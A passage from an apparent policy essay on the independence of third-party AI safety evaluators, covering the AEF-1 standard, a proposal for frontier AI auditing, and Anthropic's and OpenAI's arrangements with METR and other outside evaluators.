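AEF-1, a standard from a group of testing organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, is more modest. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Testers can adopt it without waiting for legislation, and developers can write it into contracts. But a voluntary standard can't keep a tester partly owned by a developer out of the market. It also can't reveal a data contract that both parties keep secret, so readers would need disclosures they could check.

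In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of inspection in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would get deep, secure access to a developer's confidential information and use it to verify the developer's claims about safety and security. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. This much access makes an auditor's ties to a competitor more dangerous. If Scale audited Google this way, for example, it could learn a great deal that would be useful to Meta.

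None of these proposals appears to have produced a working government accreditation for AI testers. In mid-September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology still described the American plans from legislators, the executive branch and industry as proposals. The Federation of American Scientists names four recent laws that make evaluation more important: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5. Its clearinghouse memo, published after all four, still says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they select. AEF-1 and the auditing paper were never bills, though a legislature could borrow from either.

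### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI made their own arrangements with outside evaluators without waiting for an accreditation scheme. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports themselves. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

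These evaluators can probably learn much more than Scale could from its chemistry questions. A team working inside a developer can see how it trains its models, what its tests found and which warnings it ignored. The promise that METR can publish without a veto is also stronger than anything Scale announced in 2025.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about access but misleading about independence. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't replace them for finding too many problems. Anthropic chose METR and, as far as is known, could decline to renew the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to stay has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to change a report.

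METR also works with both companies, so it has to keep each one's secrets from the other. Unlike Scale, it is not partly owned by one of them. The public still has to rely on the developers' judgment that METR and the others are competent and impartial, as it had to rely on the institute's judgment of Scale.

Without a government accreditation to consult, the six companies that have agreed to hire outside safety auditors will have to decide for themselves who is qualified. The government could accredit those auditors later and leave them in place at the companies. It could check their owners and income, test them on a model with planted faults, and require a developer that dismisses an accredited auditor to report the reason.
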